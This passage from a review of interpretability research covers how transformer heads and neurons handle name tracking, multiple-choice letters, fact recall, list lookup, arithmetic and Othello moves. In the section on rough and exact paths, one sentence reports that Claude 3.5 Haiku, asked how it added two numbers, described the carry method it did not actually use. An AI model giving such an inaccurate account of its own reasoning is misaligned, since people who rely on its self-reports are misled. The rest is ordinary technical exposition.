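These differences could not show up in the original sentences, which contain only one repeated name. Among the S-inhibition heads, L8H6 follows a rule that separates the names only when just one of them is repeated, while L7H3 and L7H9 still attend to the right position when both are. Nainani and colleagues suggest that these two heads help explain why the model still does fairly well.

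Their rule may still be unsound. In all of Nainani and colleagues' templates, the name that appears last in the prompt is the giver's, so a head that attended to the most recent name would do as well as one that tracked who was giving. A sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John, who admired Mary, gave a drink to" would separate the two rules, because the most recent name is Mary, the right answer, rather than John, the giver.

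The order in which the names first appear also affects the result, although it doesn't change the right answer. The model's logit difference was 2.83 when the right name came first and 1.20 when the wrong name did. Nainani and colleagues looked for the cause in the two previous token heads. L4H11 gives both names similar attention, but L2H2 gives about twice as much to the name that came first (roughly 0.57 against 0.27). They propose L2H2 as a point where the model selects between the names.

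The direction of this effect is puzzling, however. Attention to the right name at this stage should help later heads detect that it occurs twice and suppress it. L2H2's preference should therefore hurt the model when the right name comes first, but the model does better in that case. Either L2H2 has some other role or something else outweighs its effect. The order effect is a fault in the model's behaviour, but the evidence doesn't establish which head is responsible.

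### Induction heads with different preferences

The label "induction head" describes a pattern of attention, which can serve more than one purpose. Researchers usually identify induction heads by running a model on repeated random text, where the heads raise the score of the token that came next the first time. In the name circuit, induction heads instead pass on the position of a repeated name.

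If a word has occurred several times, an induction head could attend to what followed the first occurrence, the latest one or all of them. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, compared the induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, by giving it a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Heads 4 and 7 spread their attention about equally over all the repetitions, but head 7 also attended to the tokens around the one that came next.

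None of these preferences is a fault on such a text. Every repetition continues the same way, so all four heads point to the same next word and are redundant. Their predictions would differ on a text where the continuation changes. Suppose the minutes of a meeting state that the chair is Ann, and later that the chair is Bob. After a third "The chair is", a head that copies from the latest occurrence would favour "Bob" and one that copies from the first would favour "Ann". The latest occurrence is the better guide here, but the first would be better in a contract that defines a term correctly once and then misquotes it. Having both kinds of head could be useful if the rest of the model gives more weight to the right one in each case.

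Some of the heads also take more of the context into account. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, which made it useless for predicting the others, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. This test is not very informative about head 6, which mostly attends to the first repetition anyway.

In a harder test, the researchers made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in mixed order. A head that matched only single tokens would attend to all the versions equally, since they contain the same words. Head 7 did this for the first three phrases, but after that it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version. Most of the induction heads they analysed also attended more to the matching version.

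Saanum and Schulz measured only attention. They did not remove any heads or measure contributions to the logits, so their results show that the heads differ but not that any of them causes errors.

### Choosing a letter in a much larger model

Differences within a circuit also occur in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, hundreds of times more than GPT-2 Small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave Chinchilla multiple-choice exam questions on six topics it knew well, with answers labelled A to D. They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) that account for 80% of the total positive direct contribution to the right letter.

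The 32 heads all contribute to the same output, but they attend to different things. Lieberum and colleagues sorted them into four groups, with the warning that the boundaries are not sharp:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one particular label, whatever the right answer is.
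- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

A single letter head resembles a head that favours ")" after every prompt. Most of these heads can't find the answer alone, because the text of each answer comes after its label. The exception is the label "D", which follows the other three answers and must be right if none of them is. Lieberum and colleagues point out that several such heads could still add up to a working rule.

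Most of the 13 MLP blocks are also specialists. Each of these contributes strongly to one or two letters when those letters are right, but on questions with other answers it contributes little or even lowers the right letter's score. Specializing in different letters is a division of labour, but lowering the right letter's score is a fault.

The correct letter heads come closest to using a general method. Other heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information to find the matching letter label and copy it. The researchers suspected that the match depends on order, so that a head would find the second item in a list, for example, whatever its label.

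They first showed that a head needs only three dimensions of its much larger internal space to make the match, then varied the prompts to find out what those dimensions represent. Changing the punctuation between the answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all, and the model itself did poorly.

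The correct letter heads therefore seem to combine a general rule about order with a narrower one about the letters A to D. Whether this is a fault depends on which inputs the heads have to handle, as it did for the leap-year rule. They work well on ordinary exam questions but only partly on a list labelled O, E, B and P.

### Heads that each answer half of a question

Heads can also differ in which parts of the prompt they use. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, gave Pythia-2.8b 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's direct contribution into the share from the subject (the Colosseum) and the share from the relation (is in the country of). They called a head a subject head or a relation head if that share was on average more than ten times the other, and a mixed head otherwise.

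Subject heads favour things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads favour countries in general, such as Italy and Spain, almost regardless of which subject the prompt names. The MLP blocks at the final position also favour countries in general. Pythia predicts "Italy" because all of these components favour it. This is much like the invented Paris example, in which one head favoured every capital city and one neuron favoured every place in France.

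Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit of "true" for every multiple of 2, another adds 1 for every multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 4 scores −0.5 and is classified as false, while 6 scores 0.5 and is classified as true. Each part tests its own property correctly, but the network needs both to do the task.

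Some subject heads in Pythia contribute even when what they provide is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and its effects are visible in the model's ranking of possible answers. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

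A head that boosts "basketball" as the name of a country is wrong on its own, but it usually does no harm in the full model because the components that boost countries don't boost "basketball". Misfiring is best seen as a side effect of dividing the work among components, and it becomes a fault only if the model gives the wrong answer. The study can't show how often that happens, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten.

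They also point out a gap in the explanation of the name circuit. Wang and colleagues measured only the difference between the logits of the two names. A head that favoured names in general would not change this difference, but the model needs such heads to answer with a name at all.

### Three ways to look up the same item

Models also combine several methods when they look up something stated earlier in the text. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model can find the answer by position, taking the name from the second pair because "pie" is in that pair. Studies of short lists had suggested that models use this method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that position becomes unreliable in longer lists and that models supplement it with two other methods.

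The lexical method uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. It works well when the answer comes last in its group, as in "What does Ann love?". It can't work for "Who loves pie?", because the model processes "Ann" before it reaches "pie" and so can't store "pie" at the position of "Ann". For such questions, the model relies on what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive method. At "pie", the model stores a pointer back to "Ann", which it retrieves when the question mentions "pie".

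To tell the three methods apart, the researchers copied activations at the last token from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each method would give a different answer. For example, the receiving prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The other prompt asks about Ann, who comes second there and loves pie. If the patched model answers "jam", it used the position; if "ale", the name "Ann"; and if "pie", a pointer to the answer.

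With 20 groups in the list, the positional method largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest fell on neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive methods were more precise and had more influence in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion weights.

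They summarise the mixture in a formula for the logit of the item in group i:

logit(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive methods point to, and each w is a weight learned from data. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The positional method therefore also gives some support to groups near p, while the other two methods each support a single group.

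The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. The full formula scored 0.95. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. That version somewhat understates how well position predicts the answers, because it does not let the signal spread to neighbouring groups. When the bell curve was used to spread the signal, position alone scored about 0.76 on average. This is still well below 0.95, so the other two methods matter too.

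Position is thus a heuristic that works at the ends of a list and becomes imprecise in the middle. The lexical and reflexive methods handle different cases, depending on where the answer stands in its group. The three methods are also redundant, since they normally select the same item. The 20% figure comes from prompts in which the researchers made them disagree.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found signals for these three methods in the residual stream but did not assign them to particular heads. Separate heads might carry them, or the same heads might carry more than one, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small do. Those heads pass on both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, and Wang and colleagues found that position matters more. When they reversed only the position signal, an average lead of 3.55 for the right name became a lead of 0.99 for the wrong one. Replacing the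 name signal with that of an unrelated name only reduced the lead to 2.45.

The balance between the methods also changes with the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with filler sentences between the list items. The lexical signal weakened as they added filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. They suggest that these two effects together may help explain why language models often fail to use information from the middle of a long prompt.

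## Do language models add numbers by an algorithm or by many rough rules?

A language model can look up an item in a list by finding it in the text, but it usually has to work out the answer to an arithmetic problem. The column method taught in schools gives the right answer for whole numbers of any length. Researchers who looked for something like it inside language models mostly found neurons that each respond to one property of the numbers, such as whether the answer ends in 8. They disagree about whether these neurons act as a loose collection of rules or as parts of a more orderly method.

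All of these studies concern answers that a model gives without writing out any working. Most of the models have a single token for every whole number up to several hundred, so they must produce the entire answer in one pass through the network. A model that writes out its working can break a long sum into short ones, and the findings would then apply at most to the short ones.

### Finding the neurons behind an answer

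In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights. Each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 - 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Most of the analysis concerns Llama3-8B, which correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of whole-number divisions and 84% of multiplications.

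The researchers began by patching heads and MLP blocks one at a time, for example from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =". If r is the right answer to the prompt that receives the patch and r′ the right answer to the other, the effect is

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* the same probability afterwards. Suppose that patching cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5.

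Very few attention heads had a large effect. In Llama3-8B, three heads matter for all four operations. Each copies one token to the final position: L16H21 copies the first number, L2H2 the operator and L15H13 the second number. MLP blocks do most of the remaining computation. The first block adds information about each number at that number's own position, and the blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer at the equals sign. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the residual stream, and it was accurate only at the final position from layer 16 onwards.

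Rai and colleagues repaired bracket errors by strengthening attention heads, but the same method produced much smaller gains on arithmetic. This may be because heads mainly deliver the numbers while MLP neurons do the calculation, so strengthening the heads does little to improve it.

The circuit of heads and MLP blocks had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In this study, faithfulness depends on the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, not on how many problems the circuit solves. A circuit can therefore score close to 1 and still give a wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

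Patching single neurons showed that most of them have little effect on arithmetic. The circuit stayed highly faithful to the full model with only about 200 neurons in each later layer, or roughly 1.5% of the layer. The most important neurons differ considerably between operations, so the researchers examined a separate set of 3,200 for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers).

### What the neurons respond to

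To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues drew a map of its activation, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to the size of the first number produces a straight band across the map. One that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, because 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 have the same sum. The researchers also projected each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary to see which numbers it favours. They identified these types of rule:

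- A range rule responds when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies between two limits. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180.
- A modulo rule responds to a particular remainder after division. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 responds to subtractions whose answer is divisible by 8.
- A pattern rule responds to digits in particular places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
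- An identical-operands rule responds when the two numbers are equal. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 does this for subtraction and favours "0".
- A multi-result rule, which occurs only in division, favours two to four unrelated answers.

Some neurons respond to a property of the answer and directly raise the model's scores for numbers that have it. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers in the problem, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 5. These neurons often don't directly raise the scores of sensible answers, and Nikankin and colleagues think that later neurons use their output.

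An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covers k problems, it took the k problems that activated the neuron most and calculated the fraction of them that the rule covers. For rules about the answer, it first weighted the neuron's activation by how much the neuron's output favours the right number. A fraction of at least 0.6 counted as a match, and 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

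This percentage needs some caution, because the researchers chose the 0.6 threshold by inspecting matches, and a rule that covers half of all problems can reach it much more easily than one that covers a few. A neuron can also match several rules at once. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 most favours the numbers from 250 to 259, and it matched two ranges (240 to 270 and 250 to 300) and the pattern of a 5 in the tens place.

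### Removing the rules

A match shows what a neuron responds to, but not that the model depends on that neuron. To test this, the researchers ablated all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems.

The model could still answer most problems because several rules contribute to each answer. Some neurons also don't activate on problems that their rule covers, so removing them doesn't affect the model's answers to those problems.

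In a second test, the researchers identified which rules applied to each problem and ablated the neurons that matched those rules best. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

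These results are good evidence that the model uses the neurons, and that their labels carry information about when it uses them. They are weaker evidence that the neurons act as a loose collection of rules, because removing a step from an algorithm would also cause errors on the problems that need that step.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had expected that they might have fewer. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, either because they responded weakly or because their output vectors added little support for it.

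The comparison leaves out the support for the wrong answers, so the same amount of support for the right answer could be enough for one problem and too little for another, as in the bracket task. The small difference in support for the right answer probably explains only part of the errors.

### How three rules can pick out 158

The problem 226 − 68 shows how such rules could combine in an example with three neurons, each of which adds 1 to the logits of certain numbers. The first does this for numbers from 150 to 179, much like the real neuron in layer 24. The other two are invented. One raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, and the other raises the logits of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

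| Number | From 150 to 179 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules. A network could apply each rule without first computing the answer. The last digit follows from the last digits of the two numbers, since 16 − 8 = 8. The remainder after division by 3 follows from their remainders. Dividing 226 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 68 by 3 leaves 2, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2. The range follows from a rough estimate, such as 230 − 70 = 160.

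These three rules single out one number, but a complete set could single out any answer. Among any 30 consecutive whole numbers, exactly one has a given last digit and a given remainder after division by 3. Ten rules for the last digit, three for the remainder and 34 for ranges of 30 numbers would therefore be enough to identify every answer from 0 to 999. If each of these 47 rules responded to exactly the right problems, together they would always give the correct answer, although none could solve a problem alone.

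The range rules would not have to be exact. Numbers that share a last digit and a remainder after division by 3 are at least 30 apart, so the one closest to a rough estimate is the correct sum as long as the estimate is off by less than 15. With the last digit alone, the candidates are 10 apart, so the estimate has to be off by less than 5.

A bag of heuristics can amount to an algorithm if its exact rules hold for every input and its rough rules' errors are always small enough for the exact rules to correct. Calling the parts "heuristics" therefore does not establish whether the model adds by an algorithm.

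Llama3-8B's rules appear to fall short of this standard, because the neurons respond to only some of the problems their rules cover. If the remainder neuron in the example failed to respond to 226 − 68, then 158, 168 and 178 would tie, and small influences from elsewhere in the network would decide between them. The model is better protected than this example because it has hundreds of neurons in each layer, but it still gets some problems wrong.

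### Does the model work digit by digit?

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that the neurons are better organised than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, with separate groups of MLP neurons producing the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. This would be surprising in Llama3-8B, which receives a number like 347 as a single token rather than as three digits.

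They identified the groups with the Fisher score, a standard measure of how well a quantity separates classes. A neuron scores highly for the units place if its activation is similar for all sums with the same pair of digits in the units column, such as 7 + 1, and different for sums with other digits there. They then swapped one group's activations between two problems, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group produces only the last digit, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should change 578 to 573.

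In Llama3-8B, swapping the units group changed the answer in exactly this way for 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. The rates were similar or higher in OLMo 2 7B, a model from another developer. They were lower in Llama3-70B, where the lowest was 7.5%, for the tens group in subtraction.

The swaps mostly affected the intended digit, which is good evidence that the model handles the digits at least partly separately. But the groups are not fully independent. If they were, every answer after a swap would combine digits from the two original answers, as 573 does. The probabilities that Baeumel and colleagues report for addition in Llama3-8B imply that each swap moved 25 to 30 percentage points of probability to numbers that don't.

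The groups are also large. On average, 60.3% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. Swapping so many neurons replaces much of what the layer does.

None of these problems involved carrying, and adding digit by digit without carrying is only a heuristic. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama3-8B. They copied the units group's activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If the units group also passed on the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. The researchers conclude that some other mechanism probably handles carries, but they did not find it, so their account of addition is missing this step.

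The method also depends on how a model splits up numbers. Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit, so it only has to produce the hundreds digit first. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group, a smaller tens group that shrank sharply after a few layers, and no units group. They suggest that the tens group may determine whether a carry affects the hundreds digit.

### Numbers on a set of dials

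Another account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the residual stream at a number a is close to a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand that goes round a dial once every T numbers. When T is 10, the hand points to the same place for 36 and 56 because they have the same last digit. When T is 2, its position separates odd numbers from even ones, and when T is 100, it gives a number's approximate size. Combining the hand's position with the value of a, which grows steadily, produces a helix.

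To add 36 and 59, a model could set the hand on each dial to its position for 36 and turn it 59 more steps. The hand on the dial for 10 would go from 6 to 5, and the hand on the dial for 100 would go from 36 to 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method "Clock". Earlier researchers had proposed it for tiny networks that add numbers on a circle.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes four steps in GPT-J. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's token position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the final token position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix of the sum, and later MLP blocks convert it into logits.

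Patching supports the first step well. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the first number with its nine-number helix description, the logit of the right answer rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete residual stream. A description using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

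The third step is the weak point. Rotating a hand requires multiplications such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b),

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They showed that the helices of the two numbers go in and the helix of the sum comes out, but not how the MLP blocks get from one to the other. Many neurons that each follow a rough rule could, in principle, do it.

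Researchers considered why a model would use dials when it could represent numbers along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error changes the answer, whereas dials that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers place them far apart.

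They do not help distinguish numbers that are 10 apart, such as 85 and 95, which have the same positions on all three. GPT-J's errors fit this limitation. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors of 10 to the last step, in which many neurons raise the logits of numbers at regular intervals. A neuron that raises the logit of 95 because of its last digit also raises those of 85 and 105. This resembles the noisy promotion that Rai and colleagues found in the bracket task. The model's logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why errors are more often too low. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as missed carries would predict.

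### A rough path and an exact path

Baeumel and colleagues cite related work from 2025 by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other determines its last digit.

For 36 + 59, the rough path gives an estimate of about 92, and the exact path determines that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This is the same combination as in the 158 example without the remainder rule, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is 10 too low. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the column method with a carry, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to how it got the answer.

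### Testing the accounts against each other

All of these accounts distinguish somewhat between an answer's last digit and its overall size. They also partly describe the same things at different levels. On a map of activations, a neuron that follows the dial for 10 would look like a last-digit rule, and one that follows the dial for 100 could look like a range rule. The helix describes the information in the residual stream, while the rules describe how individual neurons respond to it, so both could be true of the same model.

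Errors of 10 therefore do little to distinguish the accounts, since they could result from a faulty tens digit, a poor estimate, or last-digit rules that support the wrong number. It is more informative to check whether the errors occur on sums that need a carry. A model that added digits separately and often missed carries would give answers that were 10 too low mainly on those sums, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find this pattern in GPT-J. However, Baeumel and colleagues did not study GPT-J, and the models they studied may handle carries well.

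Rules that depend on several digits at once are harder to explain with the digit account. Whether a number is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits together, so the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for multiples of 8 is hard to assign to the units, tens or hundreds alone. The helix's four periods do not include 8 either.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of digit groups. They looked at the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit in each of ten layers of Llama3-8B. Many followed recognisable rules, which tended to suit their group. For example, one neuron in the hundreds group responded to answers from 900 to 999, and one in the units group responded to even answers. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. It also favours their hypothesis, because neurons chosen for how well they distinguish units digits will tend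 to follow rules about units digits. A fairer test would start with all the important neurons and count how many follow a rule about a single digit.

Different models may also add in different ways. The helix of the sum explained much less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine-direction description on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

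GPT-J's accuracy raises a further doubt about how it adds. It solved 80.5% of sums of numbers up to 99 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, but only 23% of sums of numbers up to 300 in the test by Nikankin and colleagues. Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompt included an extra instruction to output only a number, which helped considerably, but a sound mechanism for addition should still not lose so much accuracy when the numbers reach three digits. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. The Clock may therefore be sound only within a limited range, like the divide-by-four rule for leap years.

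The evidence best fits a structured collection of rules. These rules often involve digits or cycles that a systematic method would also use, and neurons do not respond to arbitrary features of the numbers. But no study has traced a complete procedure, including the carry, that would correctly add all the numbers the model can receive.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

If models use many rules, they might use different ones when the same problem appears in another form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They presented each calculation as an equation, Python code and a word problem.

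Accuracy depended heavily on how the problem was written. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% as code, 75.4% as equations and 65.3% as word problems. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, solved 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%, respectively.

Naganna and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each form and selected those on all three lists. The overlap was greatest when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Ablating the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance, provided the lists were long enough (about 100 to 500 neurons per layer).

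The researchers then looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions that the model had solved as code or as word problems, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

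The model therefore had suitable neurons for equations even when it failed. Their output vectors were the same in both runs, and the rest of the network could turn their output into the right answer, but the neurons responded with different strengths. That points to an earlier cause, such as attention heads that deliver the numbers less clearly in one form than in another, or earlier blocks that represent the problem differently. It also agrees with the failure analysis by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that when the model answered wrongly, plenty of neurons matched the problem but gave the correct answer slightly too little support.

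The repair is less informative about the calculation. The successful run had already solved the same problem, so the activations from its later layers may have contained the answer. If so, copying them into the failed run would correct the output without correcting whatever went wrong in that run.

The shared neurons do not necessarily follow the same rules in every form either. On average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same categories for equations, code and word problems, although most kept at least some of their categories. Agreement was highest for addition, at 53.9%.

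Models may reuse their machinery for addition on problems that do not look like arithmetic. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, using dial-like representations of the numbers. A fault in this machinery could then cause errors in dates as well as sums.

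The 97% figure covers only additions and subtractions that the model could already solve in another form. If the model gets a problem wrong in every form, there is no successful run to copy from, and the rules themselves may be faulty.

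## Can many imperfect rules add up to a reliable whole?

Llama3-8B, whose neurons follow rough rules about numbers, got about 3% of simple additions wrong. A much smaller transformer trained on the board game Othello also seems to rely on many local rules, yet it almost never picks an illegal move. The reliability of a set of rough rules depends largely on whether they fail on the same inputs or different ones.

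### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only a list of the squares played, such as "F4", with no description of the board or of discs changing colour. Because the moves are random, the model only has to predict which moves are legal, and strategy doesn't help.

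On new games, the model's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a certain opening move. On games with that opening, the error rate was only 0.02%.

### Reading the board from the activations

The model evidently represents the state of the board, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed with linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. For each square, a probe calculates three scores, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, and the highest score determines the predicted state. Probes trained to tell black, white and empty squares apart were right only about 75% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty",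 from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99.6%.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so researchers also edited the residual stream to change who owned a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

From about the middle of the game, however, the model sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the complete board. This became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

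### A neuron that assumes a capture

In 2024, researchers looked for the rules the model uses to compute this board. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, though they could not exclude the possibility that it also uses a single compact method.

The main example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421), which concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line from the edge of the board. If a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron fires and shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. This is a reasonable guess, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4.

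An earlier neuron, L0N377, implements part of the condition by inhibiting L1N421 if B4 has not been played. If B4 has been played, three attention heads in layer 0 inhibit L0N377, so L1N421 can fire.

L1N421 responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not to who owns the discs. Suppose a player plays A4 to capture discs along a diagonal, while the opponent has discs on B4, C4 and D4 that the move does not trap. L1N421 still fires and pushes the model towards representing the wrong owner for these squares. The researchers found that the model then takes longer to compute who owns B4 and C4, but later layers correct the error. They also found that the represented owners of squares all over the board often change back and forth in the first five layers.

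The neuron's rule is a shortcut, because occupied squares often accompany a capture but don't guarantee one. The researchers also found that the rule didn't carry over to the same arrangement of discs elsewhere on the board.

### Neurons that recognise legal moves

Later layers use the board to find legal moves. For each square, 15 to 18 patterns of discs make a move there legal, which gives 1,036 patterns in total. The 2024 group found 610 neurons that each detect a set of patterns for one square with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons cover 75.2% of the patterns. When the group lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one square, coverage rose to 90.6%.

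These neurons are far more accurate than L1N421, but each covers only a tiny part of the game. Other neurons follow much rougher rules. Some respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners and edges are more likely to be legal moves late in the game.

The neurons also differ in whether they raise or lower a move's probability. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they detect by an average of 1.5%, while ablating those in the last layer raised it by an average of 15%. The researchers suggest that the last layer lowers the probability of some legal moves to spread probability evenly across the legal moves.

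Two members of the group later helped automate the search for rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

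They then ablated the neurons whose trees matched one pattern for a given square. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The trees are therefore informative about what the neurons do, but in most positions the model still gave the move a substantial probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model must have other mechanisms they have not found.

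### What voting can and can't correct

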